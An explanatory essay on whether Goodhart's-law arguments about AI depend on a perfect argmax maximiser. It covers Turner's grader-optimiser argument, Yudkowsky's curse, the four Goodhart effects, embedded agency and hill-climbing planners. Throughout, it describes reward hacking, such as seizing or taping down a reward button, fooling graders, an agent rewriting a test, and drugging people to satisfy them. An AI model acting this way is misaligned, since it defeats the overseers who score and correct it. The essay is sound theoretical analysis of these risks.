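# Do Goodhart arguments about AI depend on a perfect maximiser, and do they apply to learned agents?

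## The argument, the objection, and the question between them

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. IBM, for example, once paid its programmers by the line of code. A programmer paid this way earns more by writing forty lines where ten would do, so the line count soon becomes a less reliable measure of the work. In this example, the useful software IBM wanted is the true value, V, and the line count is the proxy, U.

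Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have based a family of arguments on this law. Nobody can write V down in full, so any goal people give an AI system is some U, and a system that optimises U hard enough will reach a point where U and V diverge. The arguments differ considerably on how bad the outcome would be. The most severe version is a hypothesis that *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) calls Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which says that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, leads to the extinction of humanity. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

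In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that Goodhart arguments about AI seem to assume an agent quite unlike those that training produces. His objection is easier to understand after seeing how the arguments work when their assumptions hold.

### Why the apparent best disappoints

IBM's programmers understood the pay scheme and could game it. The optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis, arises even when nobody games the measure. If someone picks the option that looks best among several noisy estimates, the estimate for that option is, on average, too high.

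Suppose an agent must choose one of ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a random error with a standard deviation of $2, so most fall between $8 and $12. The other five lose $20 each, and the agent's estimates for these have a random error with a standard deviation of $100. The errors average zero, so no individual estimate is biased. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

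The best-looking of the five good actions will have an estimate of about $12. A bad action looks better than that if its estimate is too high by about $32 or more. That is a third of a standard deviation, so each bad action has roughly a 37% chance of an error that large. The chance that none of the five has one is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%, so the agent picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The winning estimate averages close to $100, but the chosen action is worth about minus $17 on average. An agent that chose at random would do better, averaging minus $5.

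Much of the damage comes from the errors being uneven. If all ten estimates had the $2 error, the agent would almost always pick a good action. The damage also grows with the number of options. With fifty actions of each kind instead of five, a good action almost never wins, and the average winning estimate exceeds $200. An agent that knew how noisy each estimate was, and had sound prior beliefs about what actions are usually worth, could lower the suspiciously high estimates. But if those beliefs were wrong, the search could still favour actions whose value they overestimate.

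Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the two ideas into what he called Goodhart's curse, in which powerful optimisation of U leads to the places where U exceeds V. This can happen even if the agent has no ill will and doesn't know that V exists, because it looks for high values of U and the overestimates collect there. The errors in the ten-action case were random noise, but Yudkowsky worries about flaws in the way people defined or taught the goal. An agent that searches more widely has more chances to hit a small flaw.

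### Planners, outsiders and robots that like diamonds

The agent in the example scored every option and took the top one, an operation mathematicians write as arg max. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines arg max as taking in a function from actions to rewards and returning the action with the highest reward. A program that timed every route from home to the office and chose the quickest would be an argmax planner for a very small problem. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and this program's utility function would give higher numbers to quicker trips.

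Demski and Garrabrant, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre for theoretical work on AI risk, also drew the distinction between dualistic and embedded agents. Their dualistic agent, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. The mathematical model of such a player is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Their embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is too small to model her whole world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around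 her. A warehouse robot is an embedded agent like Emmy, because its battery, memory and program are all objects in the warehouse.

A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes from training a neural network, with no written-out objective or search procedure. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, imagined an agent trained to care about diamonds. He chose diamonds so that he could ask whether training can make an AI care about a particular thing, without having to say what humans value. In his story it is acceptable for the AI to kill everyone, so long as it makes diamonds. The designers start with a large network that has learned to predict images and text. They train it to control a robot by imitating people, and then reward it whenever it goes near a diamond. They also set out decoys, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for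 approaching them. At this stage the network acquires something like a reflex to go towards a diamond when there is one. The designers have not given it an exact physical definition of a diamond, and it does not compare possible futures by the number of diamonds in them.

### Turner's remark

The objection appeared in the comments under that post. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had called human trainers' mistakes a fatal flaw. If trainers sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, he argued, training will strengthen an attraction to things that look like diamonds, and when the robot later has to choose between a fake and a real diamond, it will choose the fake. Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator, replied that training would more plausibly leave the agent with an ensemble of slightly different attractions. Wentworth did not see why an ensemble should help,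 because if every member is an imperfect proxy, some action will probably exploit the flaws in all of them at once.

Turner replied that one person likes coffee and another does not, yet nobody expects the difference to make them enemies for ever. He thought this was because people don't maximise a single perfect criterion. They search by rules of thumb, from inside the world and with some awareness of their own thinking, and thousands of small learned preferences influence them. He wrote that this was one reason Goodhart arguments "seem Wrong to me", as if they came from "some alien universe" where the task is to align "a non-embedded argmax planner with a crisp utility function". He called this a "proto-intuition" and doubted that he had got it across.

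Wentworth still disagreed, replying that embedded search by rules of thumb is compatible with maximising a single value function that is approximate and implicit, and may be one way of doing so. Turner's post is less sweeping than the remark. In a footnote, he asks whether the robot would look for inputs that activate its own concept of a diamond unusually strongly, and grants that the optimiser's curse might push an agent slightly in that direction by accident, "but not that strongly". His story also ends with the robot's separate attractions settling into "a reflectively stable, globally activated utility function", though he denies that the result is a pure diamond maximiser.

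The remark packs together three claims, and each of them could be true without the others:

1. Goodhart arguments need exhaustive maximisation, that is, an agent that considers every possible plan and takes the very best-scoring one.
2. They need one explicit utility function by which the agent scores its plans in every situation.
3. They need an agent that stands outside its world.

A chess program searches widely under an explicit score and doesn't have to model itself as part of the world. A saleswoman with a quarterly quota also has an explicit score, but she considers only a few plans and is embedded in the world she acts on.

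Exhaustive maximisation is the top end of a scale of optimisation pressure. A rough measure of this pressure, in bits, is the number of times a process halves the field of candidates. Picking the better of two is one bit, the best of ten about 3.3 bits, and the best of 10,000 about 13. A planner with ten possible moves at each of twenty steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, and picking the best is about 66 bits. The agent in the ten-action example lost money at 3.3 bits, but only because its errors were so uneven. Researchers need to test whether the errors that matter in AI systems can be reached at the pressures real systems exert, or only near the top of the scale.

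In one sense, everything has a utility function. Turner himself pointed out in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that humanity trivially maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other. A "crisp" utility function must therefore do more than fit the agent's behaviour after the fact. The agent must carry the function within it, use it to compare plans, and keep it from one situation to the next. The robot with the diamond reflex has no such function, at least early on.

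Being inside the world could make an agent either less or more vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Turner stresses that an agent smaller than its world cannot list every plan, and that if it can think about its own thinking, it may foresee that a certain plan would merely fool it and drop that plan. But an embedded agent may also be able to get at the machinery that produces its score, whereas Alexei cannot reach into the console and alter his. Demski and Garrabrant list Goodhart's law among the problems of embedded agents.

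### Where the optimising happens

Turner's remark is about a planner, yet planning is only one of the places where something can push on a proxy.

An agent that plans imagines courses of action, rates them, and carries out one that rates well. The proxy is then whatever the agent uses to rate them. If the diamond robot has learned to plan, and its concept of a diamond responds too strongly to some odd arrangement of matter, its own search may find a plan for making that arrangement.

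Training optimises a different proxy, the reward. An algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings a little at a time, in whichever direction would have earned more reward. It does not compare all possible agents, and the agent it produces may not plan at all. In Wentworth's fake-diamond example, a trainer rewards the robot for approaching a fake, and the update strengthens whatever led it there, whether or not the robot can foresee anything. So an argument that sensible planners avoid fooling themselves does not apply to this case.

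The third place is selection among outputs. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 answers to a question, a grader (a function, another model, a test or a person) scores them, and only the top one is kept. The model may have no aim beyond producing plausible text. All the optimisation pressure comes from the selection, and the winning answer may score highest because of a quirk in the grader, much as the winning action among the ten did.

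Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find something that does its own optimising, towards a goal slightly different from the searcher's. *Why Agent Foundations?*, another essay on alignment theory, describes how this can go wrong even if the trainers label good and bad perfectly. The system may learn a target that matches the labels only in familiar situations, and then pursue that target. The essay compares this to humans, who use condoms even though evolution optimised them for reproductive fitness.

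### What the evidence can decide

Each of the three claims states a condition that Goodhart arguments require, so one good counterexample could refute it. If an agent without one explicit utility function ruins V by pursuing U, then proxy failure of that severity does not require such a function. The severity matters because a milder proxy failure, such as a line count that misleads a manager, shows nothing about extinction.

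Reading the original texts can settle whether Turner described his opponents fairly, but little else, because an author may assume far more than the argument requires. Other questions are about agents that do not exist yet, so we have to rely on conceptual argument to answer them. These are whether a planner that understands itself has reason to avoid plans that would fool it, and whether capable agents tend to turn themselves into maximisers, as the robot in Turner's story does.

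Theorems can specify exactly how errors must be distributed, and how much optimisation pressure is needed, before pursuing U stops serving V, but they hold only for agents and worlds that satisfy their premises. Kovarik and colleagues addressed this difficulty by asking what conditions a formal model must meet to be informative about particular arguments for the extinction hypothesis, without judging whether the hypothesis is true. A proof in a model too simple to meet such conditions would not make the hypothesis more or less likely.

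People and animals are bounded, embedded and rely on rules of thumb, so proxy failure among them bears on all three claims. Institutions complicate the comparison because a firm or ministry often supplies the explicit measure that its members lack. In training experiments, researchers can fix both U and V in advance, gradually increase the optimisation pressure and observe when V starts to fall. They can do this with systems that have no built-in planner, which isolates the effect of training or selection. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a trained network nevertheless contains a search procedure or a lasting goal, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Answering that question requires studying the network's internals.

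Observed AI agents are the most practically relevant cases for this question, and also the hardest to interpret. An agent that rewrites a test instead of fixing the program may have compared several plans and chosen the one its grader would score highest, or it may be repeating a habit that was rewarded during training.

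## What the original texts assume about the agent

Goodhart made his remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and it was about monetary policy, not planning agents. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to use monetary targets to guide policy. Each country chose one measure of its money supply, usually the one that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and so with inflation. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system troublesome and at times unhappy.

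By 1975 many of the relationships behind these targets had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock, inflation and property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the measures governments had chosen as targets. He calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

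He gives two reasons why a target spoils a measure. The people affected by the target have an incentive to meet it, so they change their behaviour. The authorities also want to claim success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation. The optimiser's curse may also have contributed. Each central bank had picked the measure with the best record out of several, and part of a best record is usually luck. That would explain why the chosen measures declined most from their past performance, but not why they would end up worse than the rejected ones.

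Nobody in Goodhart's 1975 example maximises anything exhaustively. A central bank with a monetary target wants the money supply to grow at a certain rate, neither faster nor slower. The banks and borrowers who respond to it have no common utility function, and all of them live inside the economy. The example therefore makes none of the three assumptions. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) built a formal model in which people who know how a prediction formula works can alter their own data, at a known cost, before somebody applies the formula to them. They found that common statistical methods then give biased predictions. The manipulators in this model look for their best option, but they can alter only a few things, and they stop when further manipulation costs too much.

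### Yudkowsky's curse and its missing conditions

Yudkowsky's version comes much closer to Turner's description. People try to teach a powerful AI their values V, and the AI ends up with a utility function U. Yudkowsky adds a third quantity, T, the formal target that the designers wrote down and the AI is trying to learn. As the AI learns more about the world, U approaches T and errors that came from ignorance disappear, but any gap between T and V remains.

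Suppose the designers define T by what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop" as evidence about T, and holds back. Later it fully scans a brain and works out that the best action under the designers' definition of T is to feed people heroin. It can no longer learn anything about T from the shouting. This example assumes that the AI has an explicit utility function, which is the second of the three assumptions.

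The argument doesn't need exhaustive maximisation. Yudkowsky says that the search may proceed by gradient ascent, which takes small steps in whichever nearby direction raises the estimate. If the estimate is too high in one direction, the search moves that way and continues for as long as the error grows. It may also miss a far bigger error that lies beyond a region of lower estimates, which an argmax planner would have found. So the argument covers processes like training, but Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect that they would do as much damage as a complete search. He also lists "mild optimization" among the possible remedies, which makes sense only if the danger comes in degrees.

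Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse in a convincing way. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, mentions later attempts to separate the cases where optimising a proxy helps from those where it harms. Yudkowsky gives a case where it helps. Suppose the true value V follows a bell curve across the candidates, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy U is V plus independent noise of the same size. The candidate with the highest U out of 1,000 will average about 4.6 on U and 2.3 on V. It is only half as good as it looked, but it is far better than a typical candidate. An argmax planner serves V well here, because no other way of choosing by U would do better on average.

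His other case is an AI trained to maximise smiles as a sign of happiness. It would get the highest score by filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. But an AI that maximised real happiness would also increase the number of smiles, though perhaps to only one in 10<sup>30</sup> of the possible number. Yudkowsky took this asymmetry as a hint about the missing condition. The peak of V is one of many local peaks of U, while the highest peak of U is somewhere else, where V is low. An agent can do the harm only if it can reach that other peak, which in this case requires the ability to build with molecules.

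### The four Goodhart effects

Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four types in a 2017 essay, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them with simple models. The actor is a regulator who cannot act on the true goal V directly, and so permits only states of a system where the proxy U reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure, which reaches about ten bits when one state in 1,000 passes. The regulator does not have to find the single best state. Manheim and Garrabrant use one explicit measure for simplicity, but say several measures together would behave in much the same way.

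**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a high score on an imperfect measure reflects some luck or noise as well as merit. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Its players will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Yudkowsky's bell curves are another instance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, and it appears at the lowest levels of optimisation.

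**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone tries to raise the proxy U in a way that breaks its connection with the goal V, or that never affected V. Examples are a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain, and a teacher who raises students' scores by altering their grades without teaching them anything. It can happen even when the person starts with an accurate model. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses such a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds enough of them in one area, they change the wind and the model is no longer accurate.

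**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between U and V does not hold. One cause is an oversimplified measure. Suppose V = *x* − *x*²/100, but all past observations have *x* between 0 and 5. In that range the second term never subtracts more than 5%, so the observers drop it and use U = *x*. When *x* reaches 50, U is 50 but V is only 25, its maximum. V falls to zero when *x* is 100 and to minus 200 when *x* is 200. Another cause is a real change of conditions, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can withstand and the gauge starts to read too low. In both cases the damage depends on how far someone pushes, and a crude procedure that pushes *x* to 200 does as much harm as a clever one.

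**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, that British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent who chooses first. For example, a supplier might want to sell expensive goods to a buyer who will test them for quality. The supplier offers a range in which the test happens to overrate the expensive items and underrate the cheap ones. The buyer then picks the items with the highest test scores, which are the expensive ones. Even weak selection by the supplier is enough to redirect the buyer's choice.

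Demski and Garrabrant write that as optimisation increases, these effects appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They offer no measurements, and the cobra story does not fit the order because the officials hardly optimised at all. The order makes more sense for adversaries that arise inside a search. A large and rich enough space of candidates will include some strategies for manipulating whoever is choosing, and only a powerful search is likely to find one.

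In a later exchange of comments, Turner cited Garrabrant's essay to support his objection. He wrote that people had coined the Goodhart concepts with a global maximiser in mind, and he quoted Garrabrant's definition of U as a proxy that "is being optimized in some way". That definition requires something to optimise U, but a threshold, a training algorithm or cobra breeders would fit it as well as an argmax planner. Turner's deeper point was that an agent's learned values are not a U that anything optimises. Garrabrant's essay can't settle that, because it is a claim about how such agents work.

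### Goodhart's law for an agent inside its world

Like Turner, Demski and Garrabrant complain that theories of rational agency assume a dualistic agent. But they draw almost the opposite conclusion, presenting Goodhart's law as a problem an agent faces *because* it is embedded.

"Embedded Agency" describes an embedded agent, Emmy, who is too small to achieve everything she wants. She must make tools, build a more capable successor, or become more capable herself by learning. In each case she relies on a mind whose actions she can't predict in detail, because if she could, she would hardly need it. Her future self is like any other successor in this respect, because to her it is also a part of the world that she has to influence. If she can't specify exactly what she wants, the successor will get a proxy and optimise it harder than she could.

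An embedded agent also can't use the standard remedy for the optimiser's curse, which is to correct estimates using prior knowledge. Suppose V is almost always within a few units of 0, and a faulty instrument always reads exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. One option reads 11.2 and another reads −8.5. The first looks much better. But a V of 21.2 or −18.5 is practically impossible, so the true values are almost certainly 1.2 and 1.5, which makes the second option better. The correction works because the agent knows how V varies and what kind of mistake the instrument makes.

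The general requirement, which Demski and Garrabrant call realizability, is that the truth must be among the hypotheses the agent considers. Alexei, the video-game player, can meet it, but Emmy cannot, because none of her hypotheses can fully describe a world larger than she is. Her prior will therefore be wrong somewhere, and if she searches for plans that look good by that prior, she will tend to find ones that look good because of the mistake. An exact search by a dualistic agent with the right hypotheses would be safer in this respect than a limited search by an embedded agent.

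Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search may produce a new optimiser. They define search broadly, as any algorithm that does significant computational work to find something that scores highly. They expect the new optimiser's goals to resemble good heuristics, which are easier to pursue than the original goal and were useful for it in the cases the search examined. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might produce something that enjoys kneading dough. This is close to the bundle of learned preferences that Turner had in mind, but Demski and Garrabrant think it makes Goodhart problems more likely, because the goal can now go wrong at two stages. They don't show how often either stage fails, and they call their work an informal survey.

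Demski and Garrabrant also provide some evidence for Turner's view. They say that most optimisation is a variant of arg max, and they suggest checking an AI design by asking what would happen if it *actually* maximised its function. They also admit that, even in theory, nobody can yet say what optimisation by an embedded agent is. When they describe what will go wrong for Emmy, their embedded agent, they therefore rely partly on intuitions about Alexei, their agent that is separate from its environment.

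### The unreflective diamond maximiser

A classic problem from Arbital, a site that explained ideas in alignment, matches Turner's phrase almost word for word. *Diamond maximizer* describes the task of writing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if someone ran it on an unrealistically large computer. It defines the amount of diamond precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. In the full version, the computer is a physical object, so the program must cope with being part of the world. The "unreflective" version removes that difficulty. The agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the universe, and never meets another agent like itself.

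These conditions are deliberate simplifications. As in Turner's story, diamonds stand in for human values. The utility function here defines diamond exactly in order to remove a Goodhart problem, since an exact definition should in theory rule out a high-scoring outcome that nobody would recognise as diamond. The remaining difficulty is connecting the word "diamond" to whatever the agent uses to represent the world.

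Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes designers who know about atoms but not atomic nuclei. They build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, so that it can count the diamonds in each by checking which carbon atoms are bound to four others. The agent then sees the results of experiments in quantum physics. Its simplest hypothesis that fits them is that a gigantic computer, made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to the agent's camera. So it tries to make diamonds in the universe it believes lies outside the simulation, and nobody can say what it would do in ours. It fails despite having unlimited computing power, because its designers left the real universe out of its hypotheses.

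Arbital also describes a realistic diamond maximiser, which would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It would probably have the same problem earlier, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

| Text | Exhaustive maximiser? | One explicit utility function? | Agent outside its world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's 1975 remark | No | No, only a target for one measure | No |
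| Yudkowsky's Goodhart's curse | No, gradient ascent is enough | Yes | Not stated |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | No, a threshold is enough | One explicit measure, for simplicity | The regulator is not part of the model, but can change the system |
| Demski and Garrabrant | No, though arg max is their basic model | Often, but unplanned optimisers may have goals like heuristics | No |
| Arbital's unreflective diamond maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

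Turner was right that the agent he described is common in this literature, but only the diamond problem makes all three assumptions, and it does so explicitly. The usual reason for studying such an agent is that a problem nobody can solve with unlimited computing power won't become easier with less. That reasoning is sound for the problem of finding diamonds in an unfamiliar representation. It's weaker for the optimiser's curse, because the unlimited search helps cause the harm, and an agent that considers fewer plans may never come across the worst errors.

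### Two opposite effects of being in the world

Turner points out that an agent inside its world cannot list every plan. At a million plans per second, the planner with 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans would need about three million years to check them all. In one year it would check about 30 trillion, and picking the best of those amounts to about 45 bits of optimisation pressure, compared with 66 for the complete search. The 45-bit figure may understate the pressure, because capable planners don't draw plans at random. A chess program ignores most lines of play and still finds very strong moves, and a planner whose rules of thumb already lead it towards high U may find plans with higher U than the number it checks would suggest.

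An agent can also tamper with a grader that is part of the world. Programmers might reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. But AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the button, and a good enough planner will see this. Researchers call this wireheading. It can happen even if the agent itself is outside the world. AIXI is dualistic and receives its rewards through a fixed channel, but the button at the other end is an ordinary object. Similarly, an AIXI that wanted to see pictures of diamonds could arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it pictures. Alexei can't tamper with his score only because he can do nothing except press the buttons on his controller.

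Demski and Garrabrant consider building the reward button into the agent as a sealed box. The box could be intelligent, work out what rewards people would want to give, and punish any attempt to tamper with it. An agent that understands its situation would still gain by taking over the box. They then discuss Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which removes this incentive.

Suppose a robot's job is to tidy ten rooms, and people press a button once for each tidy room. A reward-seeking robot compares plans by the reward it expects. Tidying all the rooms would bring ten presses and taping the button down would bring thousands, so it prefers to tape the button down. Dewey's robot instead has a utility function that counts tidy rooms, and it applies that function to the outcome it predicts for each plan. Taping the button down scores zero because it would leave all ten rooms untidy.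 The robot might also consider rewriting its utility function so that everything scores a million. It would judge that plan by its current function, which gives a score of zero because the rooms would still be untidy.

The reward-seeking robot chooses the action *a* with the highest E[*r* | *a*], the reward *r* it expects to receive after that action. Dewey's robot chooses the action with the highest E[*U*(*h*) | *a*], where *h* is everything that would happen and *U* is the robot's present utility function. Both could be equally thorough maximisers, but the first maximises a signal and the second a state of the world. Wireheading of this kind therefore does not follow from powerful maximisation alone.

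Dewey's robot can still have the wrong utility function, U. If U can't distinguish a tidy room from one with everything pushed under the bed, the robot has no reason to prefer the first. Designers could have it learn U from what people seem to want, but then it must recognise people, and it might find them easier to satisfy if it changed them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent whose goal is to give people what they want could have a motive to hand out the drug, even without tampering with its own reward signal. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure whether this is one of the four Goodhart effects or a fifth.

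## Turner's argument that values are not optimised against, and the replies

Dewey's robot judges every plan by its present utility function, so it has no reason to tape down the reward button. Turner thinks an agent like this can still go badly wrong. In several posts in 2022, he developed his remark about argmax planners into an argument aimed mainly at agents that may never tamper with anything.

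Turner calls an agent a grader-optimiser if it has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. The grader could be an abstract rule rather than a physical object. For example, the rule might give each plan the rating Albert Einstein would have given it after careful thought. The actor can't influence Einstein, because he is dead, but it can look for a plan that would have fooled him.

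### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school, and who can choose exactly what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls him value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

At first nobody can tell the two children apart. But evaluation-child plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he learns more about how she judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that keeps her son near the gym teacher, and he starts to spend his time there. Years later he understands his model of her completely, and finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead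 of the usual 8 or 9. He then draws the scribbles, while value-child keeps doing his homework.

Evaluation-child applies his model of his mother directly to the futures he imagines, much as Dewey's robot applies its utility function, so Dewey's remedy doesn't help him. His problem is that the function he applies is about ratings.

Turner clarified in December 2022 that having a grader does not make someone a grader-optimiser. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he wants a good day out. He would be a grader-optimiser only if his sole goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. The term also doesn't cover a trainer who scores an AI's behaviour and reinforces whatever scored well, because the resulting AI may not be trying to get high scores.

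### The argument in steps

Put together from the different posts, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that aims only at its grader's score gains as much from an error in the grader as from real success.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A capable agent with a rich choice of actions will therefore find plans that the grader wildly overrates.
3. To make such an agent safe, somebody would have to build a grader that gives no bad plan a winning score, among all the plans the agent could ever think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.
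4. A value, of the kind people have, is not a grader. It is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts, and the person who has it is not trying to raise its output.
5. An agent with such values, if it can think about its own thinking, will predict that a search for plans that fool it would not serve those values. So it won't carry out that search.
6. Its values therefore don't have to withstand a search for their worst errors, and imperfect values may be good enough.

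Turner accepted one exception to the claim about graders. Someone pointed out that a grader could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. No agent could fool that grader, but only because its designer has already chosen the plan. Turner's claim is about agents meant to find good plans that their designers could not have written down. He also thought the problem would be mild for an agent that can take only a few actions.

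Turner supports his claim by observing that agents with simple goals seem no easier to make safe than agents with complicated ones. Picking five flowers is a much simpler goal than making people happy, but an agent that aims to make a person judge that it has picked five flowers can fool the person without picking any. If the difficulty came from the complexity of human values, this agent should have been easy to make safe. Turner concludes that the difficulty comes from setting one part of a system to fool another.

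### A value without a score

Turner uses the candy example to illustrate what a value is if it isn't a grader. He imagines a person who values candy and supposes that this value consists of a few thousand small rules formed by a lifetime of rewards. For example, if she sees candy, she grabs it. If she is hungry and low on sugar, and a half-formed plan would take her near some candy, she makes getting it a subgoal. If she hears the word "candy" and is a little hungry, she salivates.

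She would still value candy if the rule about salivating were removed or operated at a different level of hunger. Losing that piece of her value would not make her pursue a distorted substitute.

Turner also says that maximising this value makes no literal sense. The rules take in a situation and make certain actions more likely. They need not output a number rating how good a future is, so there may be nothing for arg max to maximise. Somebody could search for the situation that makes the relevant neurons fire fastest, but would probably find a bizarre stimulus and get no candy. He calls the idea a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

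The example supports Turner's argument less than he wants. One commenter replied that a grader could be just as tolerant of missing parts. For example, a grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and take a weighted average of the grades. It would work equally well without a few of the patterns. So the tolerance comes from having many parts, and a system with an explicit score can have it too.

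Another commenter doubted that behaviour changes smoothly when the parts change. A slightly stronger candy shard would make a person eat more candy, but if the shard kept getting stronger, a plan to kill everybody and take their candy might at some point become the most attractive one. Turner agreed that there would be sudden changes of this sort, called them "a key source of danger", and wanted to know which alterations cause them. This is a large concession, because the last step of his argument depends on knowing that the likely imperfections are harmless.

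### Declining to search

A reflective agent can predict and choose its own future thinking. For example, it can decide whether to spend five more minutes on a problem, and its values influence that decision as they influence any other.

Suppose an agent that values diamonds could either look for a better way of synthesising them or imagine, in complete detail, a hostile superintelligence whose one purpose is to persuade the agent to build it. If the agent imagined the superintelligence, it might be persuaded, and might give the plan to build it the highest score a computer can store. But the agent has to decide beforehand whether to start imagining it. It predicts that this line of thought would lead to no diamonds, so it gives thinking about the superintelligence a low score (minus 1, in Turner's example) and works on synthesis instead.

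The ten-action example of the optimiser's curse, where taking the highest estimate lost about $17 on average, shows how this could work. A reflective agent would first ask what usually happens when it takes the highest estimate. If it knows that five of the estimates have an error of $100, it can work out this loss before looking at any of them. Choosing at random loses only $5 on average, and doing nothing loses nothing, so the agent has a reason to reject the search even if it can't tell which estimates are bad.

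But the agent has to know about the errors. An agent that believed all ten estimates had an error of $2 would expect the winning action's value to be within a few dollars of its estimate, so it would approve of its method on reflection and still lose the $17.

Turner doesn't claim that reflection removes the optimiser's curse. He says that if he compared three research projects while in a bad mood, he might well choose the wrong one, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to kill him. He argues that ordinary mistakes are small and accidental, while a grader-optimiser searches as hard as it can for large ones.

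### Turner's planner

Turner also sketched a diamond-valuing planner as a short computer program, which makes it possible to check what sort of search he had in mind. It works like this:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing. Predict its consequences and have the diamond shard evaluate them.
2. Get five possible changes to the plan from a learned generator.
3. For each change, predict the consequences of the new plan and have the diamond shard evaluate those.
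4. If the new evaluation is higher than the current one, keep the change.
5. When the generator offers no further improvement, carry out the plan.

The plan may itself include a different search, such as a research project on diamond synthesis. (As printed, the program evaluates the old plan again where it should evaluate the new one, so it would never find an improvement. The comments in the code make the intention clear.)

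Turner's program does hill-climbing, which is closely related to the gradient ascent in Yudkowsky's argument. It compares evaluations with a greater-than sign, so the diamond shard has to output a number or at least rank the outcomes, which Turner said the candy value might not do. He described the program as preliminary and somewhat unrealistic, but it is his one worked-out planner, and it optimises against an internal evaluator in the ordinary sense.

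A hill-climber can exert far more optimisation pressure than the number of plans it evaluates suggests. The earlier planner had ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, and so 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. Suppose the hill-climber tries five moves at each step and keeps the best, evaluating about 100 plans in total. Picking the best of 100 random plans would be 6.6 bits of pressure. But if each move adds to the total score independently of the others, the hill-climber ends up with the best of all 5<sup>20</sup> (about 95 trillion) plans it could have assembled from those moves. That is 46 bits, against 66 for argmax. An overestimate that grows a little with each step would attract this planner almost as strongly as it would an argmax planner.

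If the evaluator is wrong about only one exact sequence of twenty moves, and nothing about the neighbouring plans leads towards it, argmax will still find that sequence with certainty. A search of a hundred random plans would find it about once in a billion billion searches. Turner's planner is therefore well protected against isolated errors like this one, but poorly protected when neighbouring plans lead towards the error.

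The plans that the generator tends to propose also matter. One commenter suggested penalising the planner for departing from what the generator usually proposes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the generator proposes plan *x*, and *U*(*x*) the plan's score. A planner that balances the score against this penalty in the standard way will choose *x* with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × e<sup>*U*(*x*)</sup>. Suppose an honest plan scores 9, and the generator proposes it a billion billion times as often as a plan that fools the evaluator. The deceptive plan becomes the likelier choice only if it scores above about 50. If scores cannot exceed 10, the planner will almost certainly choose the honest plan. If the deceptive plan scores 10 million, like the scribbles on the blackboard, the planner will almost certainly choose it, even though the generator so rarely proposes it.

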